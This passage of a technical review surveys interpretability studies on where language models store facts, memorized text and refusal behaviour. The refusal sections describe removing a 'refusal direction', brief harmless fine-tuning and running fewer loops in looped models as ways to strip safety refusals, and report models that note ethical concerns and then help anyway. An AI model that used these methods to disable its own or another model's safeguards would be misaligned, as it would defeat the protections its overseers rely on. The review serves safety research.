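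The experiments cover only short English prompts on GPT-J and, for some tests, GPT-2 XL. Tracing still has some use, because it correctly identified the last token of the subject as the position to edit, and ROME works better there than at other tokens.

### Supplying a fact and turning it into an answer

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the old fact. In the example above, the edited model answers "Paris", but layers 10 to 14 still add "Seattle" to the residual stream. A differently worded question or a little more training might bring back the old answer.

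Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that localization can help with this if it targets the components that supply a fact, which they call fact lookup, rather than those that extract the fact from the residual stream and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the output, so they expected it to favour extraction components, which many facts share and which are easy to find because they act directly on the answer.

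They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a dataset of 1,567 athletes in three sports. For the athletes, they trained a probe at each layer to predict the sport and selected the MLP blocks in the layers where its accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, all within roughly the first quarter of each network. CounterFact has too many different answers for such a probe, so they first used patching to find the components that act directly on the answer, and then looked for the MLP blocks that feed them.

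The team fine-tuned only the selected components, and compared the result with selections made by causal tracing, by a faster approximation called attribution patching, or at random. These selections all had the same number of weights. They also trained all the MLP blocks and the whole model. In one task, the model had to forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often it still gave the right sport, first in the prompt format used for training and then in a multiple-choice question with four options:

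| Components trained | Training format | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

A developer who tested only in the training format would have judged attribution patching a complete success. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice question, so fact lookup, all MLP blocks and the whole model all did about as well as possible. The largest difference is between these three and the two selections based on the output.

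In another task, Guo and colleagues edited models to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a new sport. In multiple-choice questions, the fact-lookup edits produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than edits based on the other localization methods. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. The likely reason is that the early layers of models edited by output-based methods still represented the original sport almost perfectly, as measured by probes.

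The relearning result is weaker evidence for fact lookup than these two figures suggest. Training the whole model, all MLP blocks or a random selection of components also gave competitive results on the same test. On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% of the facts whichever components were trained first, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods. The experiment shows that using causal tracing to choose what to train can leave a fact easy to recover, but it gives less reason to think that only training the lookup layers would prevent this.

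Causal tracing did not select only extraction components either. For one set of 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 36.4% of the fact-lookup weights and 30.0% of the weights in the extraction MLP blocks. Attribution patching fits the argument better, since it selected 9.1% of the fact-lookup weights and 60.0% of the extraction MLP weights.

Hase and colleagues showed that causal tracing doesn't identify the layer where a rewrite works best. Guo and colleagues say their results qualify that conclusion, and the two findings are compatible. They also found the same kind of method unhelpful, and proposed a different one for a stricter goal.

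### One layer for most facts

Even if tracing individual facts doesn't help, a developer might still find one layer that works for nearly all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) looked for such layers in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, using five datasets. They edited every fact at every layer with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, and compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the layer that turned out best for each fact.

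The single layer came close to the hindsight choice. On ZSRE, a set of simple factual questions, its accuracy on the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL was 0.9993, against 1.0000 for the hindsight choice. The difference was not statistically significant in 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and it was small in most of the others. The gaps were largest on WikiBio, which is based on biographies, where the single layer scored 0.826 against 0.890 in GPT-2 XL and 0.854 against 0.930 in Gemma3-12B. Even there, it beat the layer chosen by causal tracing, which scored 0.689 and 0.682 in the same two models.

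To avoid trying edits at every layer, Datta and colleagues compute two gradients for each fact in a small sample, one for the old answer and one for the new. A gradient lists how a small change in each weight would affect the error. They multiply the two gradients entry by entry within each layer, add up the products and choose the layer with the highest total. This method was about 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer. On ZSRE it also chose better layers than tracing, which in turn did better than chance. In Gemma3-12B, for example, the overall scores were 0.782 for the gradient method, 0.751 for tracing and 0.709 for chance.

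Tracing averaged over many facts can therefore be a reasonable rough guide to where edits work, even if it is almost no help for a particular fact. How well it works depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the rank correlation between average tracing effect and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well at layers with weak tracing effects.

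The best layer also depends on the goal of the edit. For Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, Datta and colleagues found that layer 18 was best for the edited prompt, layer 40 for rephrasings and layer 11 for leaving unrelated facts alone. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer was best at preserving unrelated facts on all five datasets, probably because an edit there has little effect on anything. A layer chosen on one dataset usually worked on the others, with an average accuracy loss of about 0.02. One exception was the layer chosen for Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, which scored 0.705 on WikiBio, compared with 0.852 for the layer chosen on WikiBio.

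### Longer text

Most editing research changes a single word or name. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, also edited paragraph-length answers. They applied MEMIT to different blocks of five consecutive layers, and the choice of block made little difference to success on either CounterFact or the longer answers. They concluded that knowledge is distributed throughout the network. But the override hypothesis would predict the same result, so the experiment doesn't show where the model had stored the knowledge.

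MEMIT also did only moderately well on longer text. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, its answers scored 75.9 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the target and 26.4 for factual accuracy on follow-up questions. Deng and colleagues' method, which trains both the attention and MLP blocks of layer 7, scored 99.6 and 42.5. For paragraphs, which parts of the model an edit can change may matter more than where a five-layer edit starts.

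The choice of layer can still matter when an edit changes only one layer. Datta and colleagues used R-ROME on the same set of longer answers, at layers chosen by three methods. Editing the layer chosen by their own method gave the highest overall score in LLaMA2-7B, where scores ranged from 0.483 to 0.584, but the lowest in Gemma3-12B, where they ranged from 0.364 to 0.472.

### Choosing a layer to edit

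A developer who wants to change facts can choose a layer by trying edits on a sample of them. The sample can be small; Datta and colleagues used about 100 facts for most datasets. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compares eight layer ranges in Gemma-2-2B on the same 1,000 facts, then edits layers 3 to 10, a range that tracing had suggested.

The trial should measure what the developer needs. If the model only has to give a new answer, editing any of many layers may be enough. If the old fact must be removed, the trial should include multiple-choice questions and retraining, because an edit that looks perfect in one format can leave the fact intact. For removal, the results of Guo and colleagues favour editing the early MLP blocks that supply the fact, though training the whole model is a serious alternative.

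Neither goal requires choosing the layer where tracing peaks. In the override example, layer 6 was a good place to insert "Paris", even though tracing would have peaked in layers 10 to 14.

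## Memorized text: early-layer learning and distributed recall

A model can express a fact in many different words, but it has memorized a passage verbatim only if it reproduces the exact text. To test this, researchers usually give the model a prefix from a passage in its training data and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. The passage counts as memorized if the continuation matches the original exactly. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) used a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation to study Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public.

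The test is so strict that tiny differences can change the result. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reran it on passages previously listed as memorized by Pythia models. Between 10% and 20% of the passages failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computing set-ups.

### Recited, recollected and guessed text

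Passing the test doesn't prove that the model stored the passage, because a model can continue a numbered list correctly even if the list never appeared in its training data. Prashanth and colleagues use the term reconstruction for text like this, which repeats or counts upwards. They use recitation for text with at least six copies in the training data, such as software licences and web page boilerplate, and recollection for everything else. At every model size, most memorized passages were recitation, but recollection's share grew from 4.49% in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter one.

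A model may also be guessing some of the text it seems to recall. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inspected the rarest 6% of a sample of sequences that Pythia-6.9B had memorized. Just over half followed a template, and another 21% were slight variants of other texts. The rest continued a simple pattern or combined common ones. When the researchers trained the same model on a new passage once, in a batch of 128, it could reproduce about 12 tokens at most.

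### Evidence for the early layers

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared gradients for memorized and other passages in the 12-layer GPT-Neo 125M. Memorized passages produced smaller gradients overall, because the model already predicted them well, but these gradients were more concentrated in the early layers.

One attention head in layer 1 (counting from 0) attended mainly to rare tokens, and Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to retrieve it. In one case, replacing the word "email" in the prefix with a random token shortened the continuation that matched the memorized text by 45 tokens out of 50.

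They then tried to unlearn the memorized passages by training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. This removed more of the memorized text than training every weight, and disturbed other text less. Training a random 0.1% didn't work. As with facts, however, a good place to edit isn't necessarily where the model stored the text.

The text was also easier to recover than it appeared in the original test. Huang and colleagues repeated the unlearning and tried about 1,000 variations of each prompt. The longest match averaged 23 tokens with the original prompt, 36 when they varied its length and 34 when they swapped in similar words. Taking the best result over many attempts favours the variations, but someone trying to extract the text could do the same.

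Huang and colleagues also ran a more direct test of where a model stores text. They continued training two copies of a 12-layer Pythia model on the same data, except that one copy also saw a set of new passages. Any systematic difference between the copies should therefore come from those passages. They then copied activations from the exposed model into the control model and calculated, for each attention or MLP block:

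R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

Here p is how often the control model predicts the correct next token. For p_in, the control model receives the exposed model's input to the block and processes it with its own weights. For p_out, it receives the output of the exposed model's block, and for p_none it receives neither. If p_in, p_out and p_none were 40%, 70% and 10%, R would be 50%, meaning that the control model's own block would produce half the improvement that the exposed model's output does, even though the control model was never trained on the passage.

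R was above 50% for most blocks. It fell to about 30% for the MLP blocks in layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks in layers 1 and 4, which suggests that these blocks had changed most to accommodate the new text. But no single block held a whole passage. Copying activations at one layer could make the control model produce the next token or two, but almost never the next four.

### Recited text and later training

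Eichin and colleagues looked at the same question during training. They estimated how each part of a weight update changes the model's error on a given passage:

change in error = −|g| |u| cos(g, u)

The vector g is the passage's gradient, averaged over the update, and u is the part of the update under study, such as the part due to one training text. A positive cosine means that part helps the model predict the passage, and a negative cosine means it makes the prediction worse. Because the dot product in the cosine is a sum over weights, the researchers could divide it among the layers.

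They focused on Pythia-1B and sampled 32 recited passages, 32 recollected ones and two control groups of 32 passages each that the model had not memorized. The average cosine similarity between a passage's gradient and the update from training on that passage was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and about 0.18 for the controls. The similarity was highest in the early layers, and the MLP blocks contributed most for memorized text.

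Training on other data affected the two kinds of memorized text differently. For recited passages, the cosine with updates from other data turned negative early in training and kept falling, mostly because of layers 0 to 3. For recollected passages, it stayed near zero. Later training therefore degrades recited text more easily, and the model seems to need repeated copies to restore what other data overwrites. Selection may explain part of the difference, since any rare passage that later training overwrote would have failed the test at the end.

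The researchers got these results by simulating updates at saved checkpoints, without the optimizer's momentum. The results concern further training on general text, and the overwriting was weaker in larger models. The results do not show that a short fine-tune would remove recited text first.

Eichin and colleagues also tested whether the weights they identified mattered for recall. Zeroing at most 0.02% of Pythia-1B's weights made nearly all the sampled passages fail the prefix test. The smaller of these interventions had little effect on the control passages. Most of the chosen weights were in attention blocks, even though the learning signal had been strongest in MLP blocks. The input embeddings, which supply each token's starting vector, also had large training influences, but zeroing weights there damaged the model's general predictions as fast as its memorization.

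### Switching off late attention

Late layers matter too. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) bypassed the attention block in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself, while leaving the MLP blocks running. They tested two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models on 15,000 memorized passages per family.

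In GPT-Neo 1.3B, bypassing attention in many of the layers in the last quarter sharply reduced verbatim output of memorized text and barely affected benchmark scores. Bypassing it in the early layers also stopped the memorized text, but the model then wrote incoherently and scored no better than chance on benchmarks. When the researchers bypassed a whole quarter of the layers at once, exact matches fell almost to zero whichever quarter they chose, though bypassing the last quarter did the least damage to general performance. Bypassing a single layer had less effect in larger models.

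Exact matching may overstate how much memorized text a model loses after an intervention. If the model still has a 95% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, it will reproduce all 50 tokens only about 8% of the time. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens, and that measure fell too, but one early mistake can cause later tokens to be wrong as well.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, propose that the early-layer and late-layer results involve different kinds of memorization. They trained image classifiers on maps of Pythia's attention weights to compare ways of categorizing memorized passages. The classifiers had trouble separating recitation, reconstruction and recollection, but did much better with two categories: "guess", where the prefix largely determines the continuation, and "recall", which covers the rest. In the 12-billion-parameter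 model, the attention patterns that identified guesses were strongest around layer 6 of 36, while those that identified recall peaked in the last layer.

Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the memorized passages from Stoehr and colleagues were code, whose strict syntax makes it easier to guess. This could explain why the experiment by Stoehr and colleagues pointed to early layers, but not why Eichin and colleagues, who excluded code and repetitive text, still found most of the learning there. Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention, and they didn't disable any blocks to check that the model needed them.

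A better explanation is that most of these experiments measure either storage or output. The comparison between exposed and control models and the decomposition of training both measure where the model changes as it learns a passage, so they are evidence about storage. Menta and colleagues measured which attention blocks the model needs to output the passage. A model could store a passage largely in its early layers and still need late attention to predict the right next word from the stored information. The evidence for early storage is fairly good in small models, but none of these experiments rules out some storage in late layers.

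This limits how much a developer can achieve by bypassing late attention. The early weights are unchanged, so anyone who has the model can turn the attention back on. Menta and colleagues also tested only the most probable continuation and left stronger extraction methods for later work.

### Tokens that the control model could predict

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the control model had never seen the memorized sequences but still predicted about 25% of their tokens correctly. The 2,000-token sample included shuffled text, which is hard to guess, so the share for ordinary prose is probably higher.

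Many of the other tokens didn't depend on the prefix alone. When the researchers replaced the residual stream at one prefix token and one layer at a time with activations from unrelated text, some of the later memorized tokens never changed. A closing bracket, for example, depended on the opening bracket before it. The model seems to store information about some of the tokens and fill in the others using its general knowledge of language.

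A developer therefore can't remove everything that helps the model reproduce a passage without damaging its ability to write. The sensible target is a model that predicts the passage no better than one that never saw it, though such a model will still get many tokens right. Partial removal is risky because the model can use its general language ability to fill in the tokens between those it still stores. This may be why changing the prompt recovered so much of the supposedly unlearned text.

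### Erasing a memorization signature

Some researchers look for memorization in a model's activations instead of its output. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to distinguish memorized passages from paraphrases the model had not memorized, then tested them on passages left out of the probes' training set. A probe can succeed on these only by using something that memorized passages share. To allow for ordinary differences between texts, they subtracted the accuracy of probes that compared two sets of paraphrases. They call the difference the cross-sequence memorization signature.

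In Pythia-70M, which has six layers, the signature peaked at 0.643 after layer 4. It peaked at different relative depths in other Pythia models. An untrained copy of Pythia-70M also showed a signature, averaging 0.188 across layers compared with 0.323 in the trained model, so part of the signature does not come from memorization.

Rupa and Andy then removed the probe's direction from the residual stream after layer 4:

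h' = h − (h·w)w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. The change is rank-one, meaning it affects only one direction. The signature at that layer fell to 0.161 but partly recovered by layer 6.

Erasing the signature lowered the average log-probability of the memorized tokens by at most 0.116, so a typical token kept at least about 89% of its previous probability. Rupa and Andy did not run a prefix test, but a change this small would probably leave most of the recitation intact.

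They also trained a LoRA adapter to remove the difference between memorized passages and paraphrases along one probe direction at each of several depths. The adapter cut the probability of a typical memorized token by a factor of about 26, with little effect on other text. But the signature remained. A new probe at the last layer misclassified every held-out passage, so reversing its answers gave perfect accuracy. An auditor who looked only at the original score of zero would have concluded that the signature was gone.

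Applying MEMIT to a small transformer that had memorized nine invented secrets produced the same mismatch. The probability of recall fell from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, while the probe's accuracy stayed at 100%.

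## Refusal: recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognize that the request is harmful and then produce a refusal. Fine-tuning can break the second step while leaving the first largely intact. Researchers place refusal at very different depths, partly because some methods detect the recognition of harm and others the refusal itself.

### The refusal direction

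Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a vector that largely controls whether a model refuses. It is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Removing this refusal direction from the residual stream made models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

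Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the same kind of experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless test requests. Removing the direction lowered refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 100%. They counted refusals by opening phrases such as "I can't" and did not score how harmful the answers were.

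Du and colleagues calculated the direction at one layer but removed it at all of them, so this experiment doesn't place refusal at a particular layer. Removing one direction also isn't always enough to stop refusals. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had been through only the first stage of chat training, removing the model's own refusal direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%.

The refusal direction seems to come mostly from chat training. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the base model, which had no chat training, and applied it to the Instruct model. With the direction removed, the model still refused 95% of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse only 8% of harmless ones. By contrast, a direction that separates true statements from false ones carried over from the base model with almost no loss. Lee and colleagues used probes to show that base models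 can already recognize harm, so this ability develops earlier in training than the habit of refusing.

Researchers calculate the refusal direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In a model that refuses well, the harmful requests are also the refused ones, so this difference mixes recognizing harm with deciding to refuse. To separate the two, researchers have to compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmful requests that it answers.

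### Recognition without refusal

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the chat versions of both models on 10,000 harmless worked solutions to maths, coding and general reasoning problems. The share of harmful requests the models answered rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the smaller model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the larger one.

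They trained two probes at every layer, before and after fine-tuning, using activations at the end of the prompt. The recognition probe separated 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones. The decision probe used only the harmful requests and predicted whether the model would refuse. The recognition probe's accuracy was about 0.98 both before and after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the decision probe did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

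Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized harm but no longer acted on it. The evidence that recognition survived is fairly good, although the harmless prompts were everyday instructions, which differ from harmful requests in vocabulary as well as intent. Lee and colleagues showed with a word-only classifier that vocabulary alone can largely distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

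The fall in the decision probe's accuracy is weaker evidence because the probe had little room to beat its baseline in the first place. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B refused about 274 of the 300 harmful requests, so always guessing "refuse" would have been right about 91% of the time. The probe first beat its baseline at layer 18, by 0.6 percentage points, or about two requests. The fine-tuned models also still refused roughly 80% and 75% of harmful requests, which doesn't fit Zhu and colleagues' description of refusal falling to chance.

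Another possibility is that the fine-tuned models decide whether to refuse later, after the prompt ends. Before fine-tuning, neither model wrote out its thinking in a marked section before answering. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-3B did so for 46% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B for 60%. When the smaller model wrote out its thinking, 41.7% of its responses were harmful, compared with 1.9% when it didn't. The larger model's rates were 39.2% and 4.2%. If a model decides while writing out its thinking, a probe at the end of the prompt will predict refusal poorly at any layer. Probes on later tokens could test this.

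The model's written thinking is better evidence that it can recognize harm without refusing. In 67% of the harmful responses that included written thinking, the model mentioned safety or ethical concerns and then helped anyway.

The same training didn't have this effect on every model. Qwen2.5-14B became no more harmful in two fine-tuning runs on the same kind of data, and its decision probe became slightly more accurate. It also almost never wrote out its thinking. Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B answered fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning.

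### Why studies name different layers

Different studies link refusal to different layers, which together cover almost the whole network. *SoK* (Zhao, Li and Sun, 2025) points to early-to-middle layers. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points to middle-to-late layers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from that of *Mechanistic Unlearning*) points to the last layer. The table gives the measurement behind each result and the layers that Zhu and colleagues picked out.

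| Study | Layers named | Relative depth | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2–12 of 32 in Llama-2-7B | 0.1–0.4 | Which layers' deletion turns refusals into harmful answers |
| Zhu and colleagues | 20–26 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, 15–19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6–0.7 | Where fine-tuning changes activations more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones |
| Wang and colleagues | 15–23 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B | 0.6–0.9 | Where sparse features best separate safe answers from unsafe ones |
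| Guo and colleagues | The last of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | Where refusal becomes most sensitive to weight changes after fine-tuning |

Zhao and colleagues deleted runs of consecutive layers and recorded which deletions made the model answer a harmful request. Layer 2 was in a run whose deletion had this effect for about 76% of requests, and layers beyond 13 almost never were. This doesn't show that the early layers decide to refuse, because deleting an early layer can also end refusal by removing a harm signal that later layers depend on, as deleting layer 1 did in the six-layer example.

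Late layers can look irrelevant to refusal or nearly as important as early ones, depending on the intervention. When Zhao and colleagues disabled neurons associated with safety, the attack success rate was 10.8% for layers 2–8, 8.0% for layers 12–18 and 0.4% for layers 22–28. When they instead shifted activations in the same model towards those of harmless prompts, the rates varied much less across layers, at 66.8%, 58.4% and 54.8%.

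Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-2-2B's activations on safe and unsafe answers. The two kinds of answer were hard to tell apart in layers 0–6, separated almost completely in layers 15–23, and overlapped more again in the last two layers. The model had not been instruction-tuned and was reading existing answers. The features may therefore show where the model represents the content of a safe answer, but provide little evidence about where a chat model decides to give one.

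Wang and colleagues then used these features to choose the starting values for LoRA safety training. The trained model's responses were safe 96.2% of the time with features from layer 20, and 95.4% with features from layer 5, where safe and unsafe answers had barely separated. Ordinary LoRA reached 87.6%, so the features helped, but it hardly mattered which of these two layers they came from. Combining layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 gave 96.8%, while combining all 26 layers gave only 92.4%.

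Zhu and colleagues tested their chosen layers by using them to prevent the damage. They repeated the reasoning fine-tuning with an added penalty:

penalty = 0.5 × average over the chosen layers of (change in h_l · s_l)²

Here s_l is a direction at layer l that separates refusing a harmful request from complying with it, and the change is measured relative to the model before fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, applying the penalty to layers 15–19 lowered the harmful response rate from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below its original level. In Qwen2.5-3B, applying it to layers 20–26 lowered the rate only from 20.3% to 18.7%. The penalty almost eliminated movement along the direction in those layers, but the movement continued in later ones. Extending the penalty to layers 19–32 brought the rate back to its original 10.0%.

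Covering more layers didn't always help. When the researchers extended the penalty in Qwen2.5-7B to layers 15–23, the harmful response rate rose from 11.3% to 19.3%. So the layers with the most safety-specific change were a good target in one model but inadequate in the other, and they had to train and test the models to find out which.

Refusal may roughly follow a sequence in which early layers detect harm, middle layers choose a response and late layers put it into words. The studies in the table suggest this sequence but don't establish it, because they used different models and none of them traced the same requests through all three stages.

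### Refusal after 100 harmless examples

The case for the last layer comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After only 25 weight updates (five passes through the data in batches of 20), the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

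The result was similar with another model and another dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. With 100 examples from Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, it reached 66.9% in Llama and 73.6% in Qwen. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent the increase. Guo and colleagues gave two copies of the Llama model additional refusal training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000, and both began with an attack success rate of 0%. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, their rates were 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively.

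One existing explanation for the collapse is that a few apparently harmless examples change the weights in directions that conflict with safety. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. Fine-tuning on these examples still produced attack success rates of 52.7% to 70.6%, depending on the method and model, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on conflicting examples, though they can make it worse.

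Guo and colleagues describe the damage as specific to safety, though this is clearer in Qwen than in Llama. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%, Qwen fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and Llama from 68.6% to 55.0%. Refusal declined more than general knowledge, but 25 updates also did substantial general damage to Llama.

The method of fine-tuning mattered even more. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the same 100 examples, Llama's attack success rate was 2.4%, lower than before fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8%. A few harmful examples can break refusal through LoRA, but in this experiment a small set of harmless examples did so only with full fine-tuning. The copies with extra safety training were less stable, and LoRA raised their attack success rates from 0% to 24.5% and 11.0%.

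### Fisher curvature

To find where fine-tuning had affected refusal, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher curvature, which describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. Curvature is high if a small change in at least one direction alters the predictions a lot, and low if a small change in any direction has little effect.

They took 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals. For each pair and each weight matrix, they computed g, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability, and then averaged the products of these gradients:

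F = average of g gᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F, λ, is the curvature in the most sensitive direction. If the weights move a distance a in that direction, the predictions change by about ½λa². With λ = 2 and a = 0.1, the change is 0.01. If λ grows 11.2-fold, the same move causes a change of about 0.11.

They found that growth in the copy trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, in the last layer's MLP block, specifically the matrix that brings the widened vector back to its original size. In that copy's middle layers, curvature fell further during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained another copy on SciQ, a set of science questions, and fine-tuned it on the same 100 Alpaca examples. Its last-layer curvature for correct science answers grew only 1.2-fold.

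Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model still represents harm, but its late MLP blocks no longer turn that representation into a refusal.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret, though, because the formula ½λa² assumes that the averaged responses are ones the model would produce. Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals, a common shortcut, which makes λ depend on the probability the model gives a refusal. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the gradient with respect to that word's score is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the probability drops to 0.2, the gradient is 0.8, and its square is 6,400 times larger.

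A model that stops refusing will therefore tend to show higher curvature on refusals, even if it has not otherwise become more sensitive. This could explain part of the contrast between 11.2 and 1.2, since the science model lost much less of its ability, with accuracy falling from 90.9% to 77.4%. It doesn't easily explain why curvature rose in the last layers but fell in the middle ones, so the location of the change is better evidence than its size.

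The high curvature in the last layer appeared in the model whose refusals had already collapsed, so it may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Before the harmless fine-tuning, the extra safety training had lowered curvature about a hundredfold through most of the network. Low curvature should have protected refusal against small changes, but 25 updates of that fine-tuning broke it.

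### What the last-layer patch can show

Guo and colleagues also used patching to argue that the last layer controls the switch from refusing to answering. They measured the difference, at the position where the response begins, between the model's highest score for a refusal word and its highest score for a word that starts a compliant answer. Copying the last layer's activation from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original difference.

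A result close to 100% was almost guaranteed, because a last-layer patch leaves only the fine-tuned model's final normalisation and output matrix in use. The missing 3.1% probably reflects small changes to those two parts. The opposite patch put the fine-tuned activation into the earlier model and reversed its preference, which was just as predictable. Neither patch shows that the last layer caused the change, because the copied activation also includes the earlier layers' contributions.

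Guo and colleagues found that the effect of patching grew with depth and became dominant at the last layer. Patches at earlier layers could have been more informative, but the team patched only one position. Later attention could still read fine-tuned activations at the other positions, and this alone would tend to make the effect grow with depth. When Lee and colleagues patched every position in the same model after harmful fine-tuning, they found transitions near the middle layers.

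The behavioural collapse is the strongest result in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the patching. The curvature measurements don't depend on it either, but they have the limits described above.

A third piece of evidence comes from the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which words would score highest if the model stopped there. In the fine-tuned model, scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This resembles damage C in the six-layer example, where a competing signal outweighed a refusal signal that was still present. The logit lens reads activations without changing them, so it can't show which layers produced the competing signal.

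The speed of recovery also suggests that the fine-tuned models could still recognize harm. Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-example fine-tune, and 50 were enough after a 5,000-example fine-tune. A model that had lost the ability to recognize harm would probably not relearn so quickly. However, Guo and colleagues tested the recovered models only with harmful requests and general benchmarks, which would not show whether the models had also started refusing harmless requests. If they had, their quick recovery would be little evidence that they could still recognize harm.

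Guo and colleagues also made the fine-tuned models begin their responses with a refusal phrase. This cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one of the copies with extra safety training and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other. They take this as a sign that the knowledge behind refusal had survived. But Qi and colleagues got a similar improvement from a base model with no safety training, so a model may continue a refusal simply because the response has started as one.

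The evidence suggests that harmless fine-tuning can leave a refusal signal in place but overwhelm it before it reaches the output. It doesn't show that refusal is located in the last layer, or that changing only that layer would remove it.

### Models that reuse their layers

A few language models run the same block of layers several times, feeding its output back in as input. Whoever runs such a model can vary its depth by choosing the number of loops, without changing any weights. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops in two model families, Ouro and Huginn, in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*.

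Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally runs four loops. With two, it kept 89% of its accuracy on grade-school maths problems, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. Recognizing harm took even fewer loops. After one, a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after all four. In a larger Ouro model, the share of harmful requests it helped with rose only from 3.5% to 5.4% with two loops, but reached 34.4% with one.

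The refusal direction took longer to settle than the recognition of harm did. Azizi and colleagues compared the direction after one loop with the direction after four, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. The similarity was 0.49 in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking and 0.84 in the larger model, which also kept more of its refusal behaviour. Adding the full-depth direction after one loop made Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refuse harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. In the other two models tested, it increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts.

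All the loops share the same weights, so no weights belong only to the late loops. In these models, the depth of refusal describes how far the computation has progressed, and freezing or editing "the refusal layer" would affect every loop.

Losing depth affected ordinary models differently from looped models. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, the model kept 89% of its refusal gap (the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones) but only 63% of its maths accuracy. In the looped models, refusal tended to decline before maths ability, although the difference was statistically clear in only one of the three Ouro models compared.

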